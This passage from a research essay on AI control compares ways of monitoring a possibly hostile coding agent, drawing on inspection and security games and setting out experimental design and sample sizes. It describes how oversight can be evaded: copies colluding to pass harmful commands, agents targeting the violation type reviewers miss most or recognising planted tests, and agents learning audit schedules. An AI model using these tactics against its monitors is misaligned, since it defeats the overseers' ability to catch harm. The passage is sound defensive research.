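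The harm a colluding copy can do depends on the decision rule. In the worked case, each reviewer missed 20% of harmful commands. The next table gives the miss rates when a copy of the coding agent joins one or two trusted monitors, both when the copy reviews honestly and when it never flags a harmful command. The figures for honest review are optimistic because they assume independent errors.

| Reviewers and rule | Copy reviews honestly | Copy colludes |
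|---|---|---|
| Copy and one monitor, any-flag rule | 4% | 20% |
| Copy and two monitors, majority rule | 10.4% | 36% |
| Copy and one monitor, all-flag rule | 36% | 100% |

A colluding copy, like any corrupted reviewer, does the least harm under the any-flag rule, because the trusted monitor's miss rate stays the same. A developer can therefore let a copy stop commands but should not let it clear commands that another reviewer has flagged. So a copy should not be the second stage of a hierarchy like auto mode, where the later verdict overrides the earlier one.

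The cautious assumption in a control experiment is that copies of a model cooperate. Researchers can replace the reviewing copy with one that approves every harmful command from the worker, then report the miss rate of the remaining oversight.

Planting harmful commands among the real ones gives some evidence about whether a copy is colluding. A reviewer that passes all harmful commands will fail this test, so to collude without being caught it has to recognize which commands the developer planted. Good results on planted commands are therefore reassuring only to the extent that the reviewer cannot tell them from the worker's own.

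## How an adaptive opponent changes the comparison

A hostile agent that knows the oversight architecture can choose the kind of violation the reviewers catch least often. Two architectures that do equally well on the developer's planted commands may perform very differently against this agent.

Security engineers have long separated accidents from attacks. In *Security Engineering*, Schneier calls a machine subject to random errors "Murphy's computer" and borrows the phrase "programming Satan's computer" for the harder problem of writing software that someone is trying to defeat. The distinction affects how to spend a limited budget. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) showed in *Nature plays with dice* that a defender protecting a set of sites against chance should concentrate resources where they do the most good, but should spread them against a deliberate opponent to reduce the damage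 possible at the most vulnerable site.

### Average and worst-case miss rates

Suppose violations come in several types, and type i makes up a share wᵢ of all violations. If the reviewers miss a share mᵢ of that type, then

average miss rate = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

worst-case miss rate = the largest mᵢ.

The average suits accidents, because they do not become more common where the reviewers are weak. An opponent who knows the architecture and can commit any type of violation will choose the one with the largest mᵢ, so the shares observed in ordinary use no longer matter. (If some types do more harm than others, the opponent will weigh harm against the chance of detection.)

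Worst-case rates are harder to estimate. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of violations of each of ten types, and researchers test 20 violations per type. There is a 76% chance that at least one type will show a catch rate of 80% or lower just by chance. To avoid this bias, researchers can identify the weakest type on one set of cases and measure its miss rate on another.

### Two reviewers with opposite strengths

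Reviewer A catches 90% of type 1 violations and 30% of type 2, while reviewer B catches 30% of type 1 and 90% of type 2. Each flags 5% of harmless commands, and their errors are independent within each type. The developer can use A for every command, have software pick one of the two at random for each command, or use both under the any-flag rule.

| | A alone | Random draw | Both, any-flag rule |
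|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, both types equally common | 60% | 60% | 93% |
| Catch rate, opponent knows the arrangement | 30% | 60% | 93% |
| Catch rate, opponent also knows the draw | 30% | 30% | 93% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% | 9.75% |
| Reviews per harmless command, working in turn | 1 | 1 | 1.95 |

Choosing the reviewer at random doubles the catch rate against an opponent who knows the arrangement, without adding reviews, but only if the opponent cannot learn which reviewer was chosen before choosing a violation. Using both reviewers does not depend on secrecy, because together they miss 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% of either type of violation. This is less than the 16% they would miss if their errors were independent across all violations, because their errors are negatively correlated.

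Adding the second reviewer nearly doubles the cost and the false alarms. If the scores follow the bell curves used earlier, raising both thresholds until the pair flags only 5% of harmless commands lowers its catch rate from 93% to 87%, still well above the random draw's 60%. But if the developer can afford only one review per command, the random draw catches more than having both reviewers check a random half of the commands, which would catch 46.5%.

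An ordinary test set can rank the arrangements in the wrong order. If 80% of its violations are type 1, A alone catches 78% of all violations and the random draw catches 60%. The developer would probably choose A alone, which catches half as many violations as the random draw once the opponent adapts. The test set would also understate the second reviewer's value. Adding B to A raises the catch rate by 15 percentage points on the test set, but by 63 points against an opponent who knows the arrangement.

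An even draw is best here only because the reviewers' catch rates mirror each other. If B instead caught 50% of type 1 and 80% of type 2, an even draw would catch 70% of type 1 but only 55% of type 2, and the opponent would choose type 2. Drawing B two-thirds of the time would catch 63.3% of both types, so the opponent would gain nothing by choosing one over the other.

Neither arrangement helps much with a violation that both reviewers tend to miss. Suppose each catches only 20% of a third type of violation, and together they catch 36%. If this type makes up 2% of the test set, it lowers their average catch rate only from 93% to 92%, but their worst-case rate from 93% to 36%. A reported worst-case rate can therefore be too high if the researchers leave a type of violation out of their tests.

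### Why inspectors randomize

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and a party who may gain by breaking a rule. Such games grew out of arms control studies in the 1960s, according to the survey *Inspection Games* by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995).

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses ticket checks on public transport as an example. If inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would pay, and the checks would waste money. If they checked nobody, nobody would pay, and checking would become worthwhile. No fixed choice is stable, because one side always has a reason to change. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, both randomize.

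Let f be the fare, b the fine and e the cost of checking one passenger. Passengers are indifferent between paying and not paying when the expected fine equals the fare, so inspectors check with probability f/b. Inspectors are indifferent when the expected fine from a check equals its cost, so a share e/b of passengers travel without a ticket. With a fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €1.50 per check, inspectors check 5% of passengers, and 2.5% of all passengers do not pay.

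In this equilibrium, fines exactly cover the cost of checking. In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus attributes part of the shortfall to checks that were not purely random.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to an AI model that answers questions and an AI auditor that decides whether to check the answers. The answering model gains Ω from a persuasive wrong answer and loses D if an audit exposes it. In equilibrium, the auditor checks with probability Ω/D, and the share of good answers depends only on the auditor's rewards and costs. Doubling the penalty D therefore halves the auditing and leaves the share of good answers unchanged. In Avenhaus's game, a heavier fine does reduce fare dodging, but only because the inspector collects it. Agarwal and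 colleagues add that training may not settle at the equilibrium in their model.

A developer cannot look up these gains and losses for a hostile agent, just as it cannot look up the price of silence in Tirole's model. But comparing reviewers A and B requires only catch rates, which researchers can measure.

An opponent that can see past inspections is harder to catch. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a game in which the inspector has fewer inspections than periods and the violator can count them. Suppose there is one inspection for four periods, and the violator loses as much from detection as it gains from success. By the paper's formula, the inspector should give each of the first three periods a 20% chance of being the one inspected and the last a 40% chance, so that the threat of inspection lasts as long as possible. If the violator could not see the inspections,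 the inspector could give every period a 25% chance. A developer who can run only a few audits per session should therefore not let the agent see when they have run out.

Announcing the inspection probabilities can help the inspector. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector commits to the random schedule in advance, the other side, which would otherwise sometimes break the rule, obeys it as long as inspections remain.

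### Security games

In a security game, a defender has too few guards to cover every target, and an attacker chooses which one to attack. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two systems based on such games. One schedules police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and the other assigns armed marshals to American flights.

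The defender should check valuable targets more often, but not always. Suppose an expert has time to check only one of two systems, and an unnoticed attack would do four units of damage to the first system and one to the second. If the expert always checks the first, an informed attacker chooses the second and does one unit of damage. If the expert checks each system half the time, the attacker chooses the first and does two units on average. Checking the first system 80% of the time and the second 20% limits the expected damage to 0.8 units, whichever system the attacker chooses.

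The defender may not know whether the attacker can observe these probabilities. Korzhyk and colleagues show that this often does not matter. In a broad class of games, the best mix against an attacker who observes the probabilities is also an equilibrium choice against one who does not. The result can fail if the attacker can hit several targets at once, as a team of coding agents might.

### Predictable and unpredictable inspections in Chile

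A field experiment in Chile tested whether unpredictability helps. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, an overfished species, every September while the fish reproduce. Vendors travel between outdoor markets in groups called circuits. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the national fisheries service to randomize inspections across 106 circuits in September 2015. Vendors caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

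Inspectors visited 83 of the circuits, 39 on a consistent weekly schedule and 44 on days that the researchers varied at random without changing the number of visits per week. The researchers also varied whether a circuit had one visit a week or two. To measure illegal sales independently of the inspectors, they sent mystery shoppers to try to buy hake. The shoppers made about 900 visits and did not know which circuits were in which group.

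The share of stalls selling hake fell by 36 percentage points in circuits with neither inspections nor an information campaign. The table shows how much further it fell under each kind of inspection.

| Inspections | Additional fall in percentage points (standard error) | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 6.0 (8.3) | $13.11 |
| Unpredictable | 19.2 (9.4) | $4.51 |
| Twice a week | 7.0 (9.5) | $17.79 |
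| Once a week | 16.2 (9.0) | $4.13 |

The difference between predictable and unpredictable schedules was statistically significant (p = 0.036). Unpredictable inspections cost about 10% more to run, because inspectors had to be on call for longer, but they saved about three times as many fish. The difference between one visit and two was not significant (p = 0.28). Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak argue that vendors learned the weaknesses of the inspections sooner when visits were frequent. This would explain why the extra visits seemed to backfire, but the experiment does not establish that the visits backfired.

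Inspections reduced sales of fresh hake on open display by 17.8 percentage points. They reduced sales of hake in any form by only 13.0 points, a reduction that was not statistically significant. A study that counted only the sales inspectors could easily see would therefore have overstated the benefit.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model also includes a case in which predictable inspections are better. Suppose a vendor earns $20 from selling hake and faces a $200 fine, so a 10% chance of inspection is enough to deter a sale. If inspectors have a total inspection probability of 12% to divide between two markets, splitting it equally deters nobody, while concentrating it on one market deters sales there. If they have more than 20%, splitting it equally deters sales in both. This argument depends on deterrence, so it would not apply to an agent that attempts violations whatever the penalty.

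After the experiment, the fisheries service made its inspections less predictable and focused them on the most strategic markets, according to J-PAL's *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*. The experiment lasted one month and involved people who learned the schedule from experience. An AI agent might learn it faster or not at all, so the size of the effect may be different. But the two groups had the same kind of inspectors and the same number of visits per week, so the experiment is unusually direct evidence that how inspections are arranged can, by itself, change how well oversight works.

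### What to assume the opponent knows

Models of patrolling usually assume a well-informed attacker. In *Strategy Synthesis in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (2015), the attacker knows the defender's strategy and watches its moves, but cannot predict its random choices. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) describes the same assumption in security games, where the attacker knows the probability of each defender action but not which action will be drawn.

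A sensible starting point for control experiments is to assume that the agent knows the oversight design but not the outcome of its random draws. Anthropic has published the design and error rates of auto mode, so future models could learn them from their training data. Training data can't reveal the result of a random draw that software makes after the agent submits a command.

In *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated a company that misreports its results and an auditor who checks four of twelve reports, chosen at random. The auditor detected the misreporting in all 30 runs when the choice was kept private, but never when the company knew which four would be checked. The simulated company followed simple fixed rules, so a cleverer one might have done better. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent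 AI Systems* (2026) recommends auditing AI agents at random as well as when they behave suspiciously, so that they cannot behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

### The cost of assuming a perfect opponent

Critics of arms inspections have objected to assuming that a country might break a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that a country has reason to comply with a treaty without working out what it would gain by breaking it. The same reasoning supports assuming a hostile agent in a control experiment.

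Korzhyk and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may not respond optimally, and a developer who prepares for a perfect opponent may protect less well against ordinary violations. In the example where 80% of ordinary violations are type 1, switching from A alone to the random draw lowers the catch rate on ordinary violations from 78% to 60%. Suppose that with probability k the opponent knows the arrangement and chooses type 2, and that otherwise its violations follow the ordinary mix. A alone then catches 78 − 48k percent of violations, which is better than the random draw if k is less than 37.5%.

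Brown and Cox (2011) show in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* how much the best defence depends on what an attacker can find out. In their example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, preventing 90% of the harm it would do, or partly for both, preventing 80% of the harm from either. An attacker who knows only these odds will choose B, so the defender should prepare for B. If the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and will switch to A if not, preparing for both prevents more harm. But more knowledge does not always make an attacker more dangerous. An attacker who could find out about both plans would give up 28% of the time, because neither would work.

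When the defender does not know what the attacker can learn, Brown and Cox recommend setting out the plausible range and choosing the defence with the best worst case within it. For reviewers A and B, a developer might be able to justify only that k is between 20% and 60%. A alone could then catch as little as 49%, so the random draw is safer. With evidence that k is at most 30%, A alone would be the better choice because it would catch at least 63%.

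## How to run an experiment in which only the architecture changes

The Gujarat auditing experiment and the Swedish breast-screening trial each changed several things at once, so neither could show how much each change contributed. An AI developer can separate such effects by giving the same models the same tasks under different oversight arrangements. The difficulty is keeping everything else the same.

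### Eight arrangements of the same reviewers

Suppose a developer has two cheap monitors and one stronger, costlier reviewer to oversee the coding agent. Both monitors read every command, one after the other, and the stronger reviewer has time to decide 2% of commands. The developer wants to choose a setting for each of three features:

| Feature | One setting | The other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Any-flag | All-flag |
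| First monitor's verdict | Hidden from the second monitor | Shown to the second monitor |
| Commands the stronger reviewer decides | A random 2% | The 2% that the monitors flag (escalation) |

A factorial experiment tests every combination of settings, which here gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 arms. In the four arms without escalation, software blocks any flagged command outside the random 2%. Without the random sample, only the escalation arms would have the stronger reviewer, and the developer could not tell whether a lower miss rate came from the arrangement or from the extra reviewer.

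Changing one feature at a time would take fewer arms but could mislead. In breast screening, the value of hiding the first reading depended on the decision rule. A developer who tested hidden verdicts under only one decision rule might draw the wrong conclusion about their value under the other rule.

### What stays fixed

All eight arms should have the same models, tasks, computing budget and overall false-alarm rate, and reviewers should receive the same information apart from the earlier verdict. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, build on a proof by Ao and colleagues that a difference in performance between two architectures cannot be attributed to coordination if they also differ in tools, retrieved text or transcript length. They therefore gave one model the same tools and prompts in five arrangements, which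 forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction markets. They let total computing vary and reported how much each arrangement used. That is reasonable for a buyer comparing finished products, but it does not show which arrangement makes the best use of a given computing budget.

The test format should be the same in every arm too. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study by Gringras of 62,808 runs with six frontier models, which found that the software around a model had little effect on measured safety once the evaluation format was constant. If people review some of the commands, sessions should also have the same number of cases in every arm, because Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

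### What each arm needs afresh

The developer has to set the monitors' thresholds separately in each arm, so that the experiment does not measure caution instead of skill.

Small errors in setting thresholds can noticeably change the share of harmful commands that reviewers miss. In the bell-curve example, two reviewers under the any-flag rule miss 29% of harmful commands at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but 23% at 1.5%. A developer who sets thresholds using 1,000 harmless commands and sees ten false alarms can conclude only that the true rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. With 10,000 commands and 100 false alarms, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%. Harmless commands are easy to collect, so there is little reason to use a small sample.

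Once the thresholds are final, the opponent prepares against each arm separately. It should have the same description of the design, the same computing budget and the same number of practice attempts in every arm. It should practise on scenarios that don't count towards the result, so that a trick that worked once by luck does not affect the result. If the developer later adjusts a threshold, the opponent must prepare again.

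### How an unequal budget produces a false effect

Suppose the arms with hidden verdicts use three monitors and the arms with visible verdicts use two. In the bell-curve example, at 5% false alarms, the any-flag rule misses 8.8% of harmful commands with two monitors and 4.6% with three. Hiding verdicts would appear to cut misses almost in half even if it had no effect.

Using the same number of monitors does not guarantee the same number of reviews either. When monitors work in turn, two under the any-flag rule perform about 1.97 reviews per harmless command, while three under the all-flag rule perform only 1.50. The three also miss fewer harmful commands, 4.7% compared with 8.8% for the two. The rules are nearly tied when each has two monitors, but the all-flag rule is clearly better when both are allowed the same number of reviews. Having both monitors read every command, as in the eight-arm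 design, makes the number of reviews equal but gives up the reduction in reviews that comes from working in turn. The developer has to decide whether to compare the rules with equal numbers of monitors or equal numbers of reviews.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, show how budgets affect published comparisons. They tested single models and five kinds of agent team on questions that required combining several facts, with the same limits on reasoning tokens, the word fragments that a model produces while thinking. With 5,000 tokens, a single model was right 42.7% of the time, and teams that debated were right 42.0% of the time on average. A single model with 500 tokens was right 39.0% of the time, so comparing it with the 5,000-token teams would wrongly credit debate with a three-point gain.

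Two arms with the same token limit can use different amounts of computing. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced about twice as much visible reasoning in a sequential team as it did alone. A developer should match the computing that each arm actually uses.

A better arrangement can keep its advantage even when budgets are equal. Tran and Kiela found that the sequential team overtook the single model when they heavily corrupted the input text. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compares ways to check artificial websites built for training agents. A single verifier produced 70.4% feasible tasks, while coordinated checking produced 87.4% with nearly the same token budget.

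### How a stale opponent produces a false effect

Reviewer A from the earlier example catches 90% of type 1 violations and 30% of type 2, and reviewer B does the reverse. An opponent that has prepared against A attempts only type 2, so A misses 70% of its attacks. The developer then replaces A with B and replays the recorded attacks. B misses only 10% of them, which appears to be an improvement of 60 percentage points. But if the opponent prepares again, this time against B, it switches to type 1 and B also misses 70%, so there is no real improvement.

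If the developer had started with B and switched to A, A would have looked 60 points better. Replaying attacks makes whichever arm the opponent did not prepare for look better. In the eight-arm experiment, a library of attacks developed against the current system would therefore tend to make every alternative look like an improvement. Prewritten examples can cause a similar problem with reviewers, as when they hid models' leniency towards their own work.

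### A worked model without an opponent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, carried out one of the largest experiments of this kind. Their study, which they later revised, compares five architectures:

- a single agent
- an independent team, whose members work separately before a final step joins their outputs without comparing them
- a centralized team, where an orchestrator assigns work and checks the results
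- a decentralized team, whose members debate with one another
- a hybrid, which has an orchestrator and also lets members communicate directly.

The researchers ran these five architectures on six benchmarks covering web research, finance, planning in the game Minecraft, office tasks, software repair and command-line work. Nine models completed four of the benchmarks and eight completed the other two, which gives 9 × 5 × 4 + 8 × 5 × 2 = 260 configurations. The researchers kept the prompts and tools the same throughout and matched the reasoning budget at an average of 4,800 tokens per trial.

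| Architecture | Average success rate | Turns per task | Error amplification in the traces | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The averages combine tasks with very different results. Centralized teams scored 80.8% higher than single agents on finance, where members could research separate questions. On Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than single agents.

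The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 do not mean that teams failed 17.2 and 4.4 times as often as a single agent. Single agents already failed 53.4% of the time, so even a team that always failed would fail only 1.9 times as often. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a summary of the study's earlier version, could give the wrong impression because it describes error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. Even if single agents rarely failed, the ratio could not exceed the number of agents when their errors are independent, as *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves. That limit would be 3 for the independent teams, which had three agents.

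According to the revised study, the factors measure how much extra work coordination failures caused, which the researchers estimated by analysing tokens in the records of each run. They used one value per architecture for all six benchmarks. They put the ratio of failure rates at only about 1.1 to 1.3, and the average success rates imply even smaller ratios for most teams, as the last column of the table shows. The contrast between 17.2 and 4.4 is still some evidence that a checking step limits the spread of errors. But the independent teams had no vote or comparison of any kind, so they do not represent parallel monitors whose verdicts are combined by a decision rule.

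Kim, Gu and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict performance from the strength of the AI model, the task and the coordination measures. It explained 37.3% of the variation in performance on configurations left out of the fitting. A simpler version, with only model strength, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36.0%, so the coordination measures added little. The earlier version of the study, with 180 configurations and four benchmarks, had reported 51.3%.

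The full model was better at ranking architectures than at predicting scores, and it picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. But for each of three newer AI models tested on web research, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid would be best.

Although the reasoning budgets matched, the hybrid evidently used more tokens in total than the single agent. It succeeded nearly as often but had only a fifth as many successes per 1,000 tokens. A control experiment should count the messages between reviewers as part of token use.

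The study's most important limitation for AI control is that it had no hostile agent. All the agents were trying to complete the task, and the researchers measured success rather than misses and false alarms. An orchestrator that catches a colleague's arithmetic error may not catch a violation designed to get past it. Developers can reuse the study's crossed design and its fixed prompts and tools, but its ranking of architectures is weak evidence of which would best contain a hostile agent.

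### How many attempts each arm needs

Suppose one arm misses 10% of harmful attempts and another misses 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the developer needs

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

attempts per arm, where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and p̄ is their average. Here that is about 435. Detecting a fall from 20% to 10% takes about 200 attempts per arm, but a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,320. The better the oversight is, the more expensive it becomes to show that one arrangement beats another.

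The formula assumes that attempts are independent. Developers usually write a few scenarios, such as an agent with access to a payroll database, and produce many variants of each. If a monitor misses one variant, it will probably miss others of the same scenario. With m variants per scenario and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the required number of attempts is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Ten variants and a correlation of 0.2 give a design effect of 2.8, which raises 435 attempts to about 1,220.

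| Variants per scenario | Scenarios per arm | Attempts per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 435 | 435 |
| 5 | 157 | 785 |
| 10 | 122 | 1,220 |
| 50 | 94 | 4,700 |

More variants cannot replace new scenarios. With a correlation of 0.2, the experiment would still need 87 scenarios, no matter how many variants each one had. Rerunning identical attempts also helps only up to a point. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), asking a model each question twice removes a third of the variance in its average score, but no number of repetitions removes more than two-thirds.

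Miller also found that accounting for clustering roughly tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage, but raised it by only 10% on another reading test. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a programming benchmark with 84 tasks built on 11 shared game worlds, had a correlation of almost exactly zero within worlds and a design effect of 1.00. A developer should therefore estimate the correlation in a pilot study. Ignoring this correlation is risky, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Messing's finding that typical evaluation software gives standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small.

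Attempts by the same opponent also form a cluster, because they all reflect the same plan. Suppose five separately prepared opponents each make 244 attempts, and attempts by the same opponent have a correlation of just 0.02. The design effect is 5.9, so the 1,220 attempts provide about as much information as 208 independent ones. With only one opponent per arm, the developer could not tell whether an architecture did badly because it was weak or because its opponent happened to have a good plan, however many attempts that opponent made. When agents influence one another, as in Vaid's networks of 256 agents, the independent unit is the whole network.

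### Running the same scenarios in every arm

Some scenarios are harder to oversee than others. If the arms get different scenarios, one arm may get more of the hard ones by chance. A paired design avoids this by running every scenario in every arm. Each human reviewer should see a given scenario in only one arm, because they would remember it from earlier runs.

In a paired comparison of two arms, only scenarios where one arm misses the violation and the other catches it help show which arm is better. If the arms miss 10% and 5%, and both miss the same violation in 4% of scenarios, then the first arm alone misses 6% and the second alone misses 1%. About 217 scenarios are then enough, half the number that separate samples would need for each arm. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar reduction in real data. Across 40 pairs of language models, the paired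 test needed fewer questions by a median factor of 2.15, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39.

A paired comparison can still have too few tasks to detect a real improvement. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) analyses a paired comparison on 60 tasks. At least six tasks had to change, all in the same direction, before the result could be significant. If a method improved 5% of tasks, the comparison would have detected the improvement only 7.9% of the time. Detecting it reliably would have taken 157 tasks.

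An adaptive opponent makes pairing harder. A paired experiment needs the fewest runs when both arms review exactly the same commands, but then the opponent can't adapt its attacks to each architecture. The developer can instead pair the scenarios, giving the opponent the same task, files and harmful goal in each arm and letting it choose its method. Outcomes will then be less similar between arms, so the experiment will need more runs. Harmless commands don't have this problem, so the developer can use identical ones in every arm when setting thresholds.

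### Measuring interactions

In a factorial experiment, the developer uses the same attempts to measure the effects of hiding verdicts, the decision rule and escalation. For example, the average effect of hiding verdicts is the difference between the four arms that hide them and the four that show them. If clustering and pairing are ignored, 435 attempts on each side of this comparison means about 109 per arm, or 870 in total. Three separate two-arm experiments of that size would need 2,610.

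An interaction is a difference between effects. If hiding verdicts cuts misses by eight percentage points under the any-flag rule and by three under the all-flag rule, the interaction is five points. Estimating it takes about four times as many attempts as estimating an average effect of the same size, because it compares two differences, each based on half the data. The eight-arm experiment would need about 3,480 attempts in total. A developer who cannot run that many should say in advance that the experiment measures average effects, and should not treat a non-significant interaction as evidence that no interaction exists.

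*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to AI agents, such as tools, memory and a prompt to reflect on each step. On one question-answering benchmark with a small model, the sum of the components' separate effects accounted for 92% of the variation in average scores. Including interactions between pairs of components made predictions for unseen combinations worse, because 32 averages were too few to estimate the interactions well.

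But the best combination depended on the task. Tools alone did best on questions that required looking up facts, while tools, structured reasoning and reflection together did best on mathematics. A developer who had tested only the full set of components would have missed both combinations. Liu tested how well agents completed tasks, not oversight, so the interactions between reviewers could be larger.

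### Decisions to make before seeing the results

Eight arms give 28 pairs. If the arms were all equally good and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 76% chance that at least one pair differed significantly at the 5% level. A developer who looks at all 28 and reports the most striking difference will often report noise. *Preregistration* (publishing the plan before collecting the data) prevents this by fixing which comparisons count.

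For the coding agent, the plan should name the main comparison and the smallest difference worth detecting. It should also specify the false-alarm rate, the computing budget, the method for setting thresholds, the number of opponents, how much preparation each gets, and when data collection stops. Comparisons outside the plan are still useful for generating hypotheses if the developer labels them as exploratory.

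Nechepurenko and Shuvalov specified five predictions about how their arrangements would fail. Three came out in the predicted direction, and they reported the other two as failures. No difference between any two arrangements remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons, so 100 questions were too few. The library *evalci* (2026) corrects for multiple comparisons across every pair of models, including those the user might prefer not to report. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends paired and clustered analysis to more than two models on the same questions. The same methods suit eight arms with shared scenarios.

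*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes two further precautions. The first is a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to check that the method finds no difference where none exists. Here the developer would run one arm twice, with separately prepared opponents. The second is to set equivalence bounds in advance. To claim that hiding verdicts makes no practical difference, the developer has to show that the effect lies within, say, two percentage points of zero, because a statistically insignificant result could come from a small sample.

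### Whether results carry over to stronger models

Direct comparisons of monitoring arrangements already exist. *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* found that diverse monitors can outperform similar ones. *No One Monitor Fits All* found that no arrangement was best for every model and task.

Results from agent teams also vary with the model. In Liu's experiment, adding reflection to tools lowered a small Llama model's score from 0.284 to 0.212 but raised a larger one's from 0.369 to 0.441. Liu ran the larger model only once per combination, so the reversal is only suggestive. The most robust result from Kim, Gu and colleagues was that extra agents helped less when a single agent already did well, and the benefit tended to disappear once that agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. If oversight behaves similarly, a second monitor could become less valuable as the first one improves,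 though a stronger opponent might make it more valuable.

Even models with the same overall capability can gain different amounts from working in teams. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which scored equally on a general index of model ability. On web research, the best team outperformed a single agent by 6.7% with GPT-5.2 and by 38.9% with Gemini 3 Pro.

Some results are more stable than others across model versions. Tran and Kiela found that single agents matched or slightly beat sequential teams across several generations of Gemini. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) found that the direction of an effect changed less than the baseline rate of the behaviour between versions of a model. A finding that hidden verdicts reduce misses is therefore more likely to hold after a model upgrade than a finding that they reduce misses from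 10% to 5%.

More capable models might even strengthen the case for hiding verdicts. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* argues that larger models defer more to a consensus, because they produce more persuasive reasons for it, and that greater scale does not reduce sensitivity to the order of decisions. It is a position paper, and neither it nor the evidence on stability involves an opponent that adapts to the reviewers.

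Upgrading the coding agent, which is the opponent, can alter the ranking of arms in a different way from upgrading a monitor, which is part of the defence. A developer can test for this by adding model strength as a fourth feature, with a weaker and a stronger version of the agent, which doubles the number of arms to 16. A smaller test is to repeat only the two best arms whenever a model changes, with new thresholds and a newly prepared opponent. This would show whether the best arm still beat the runner-up, but not whether one of the six discarded arms had become the best.
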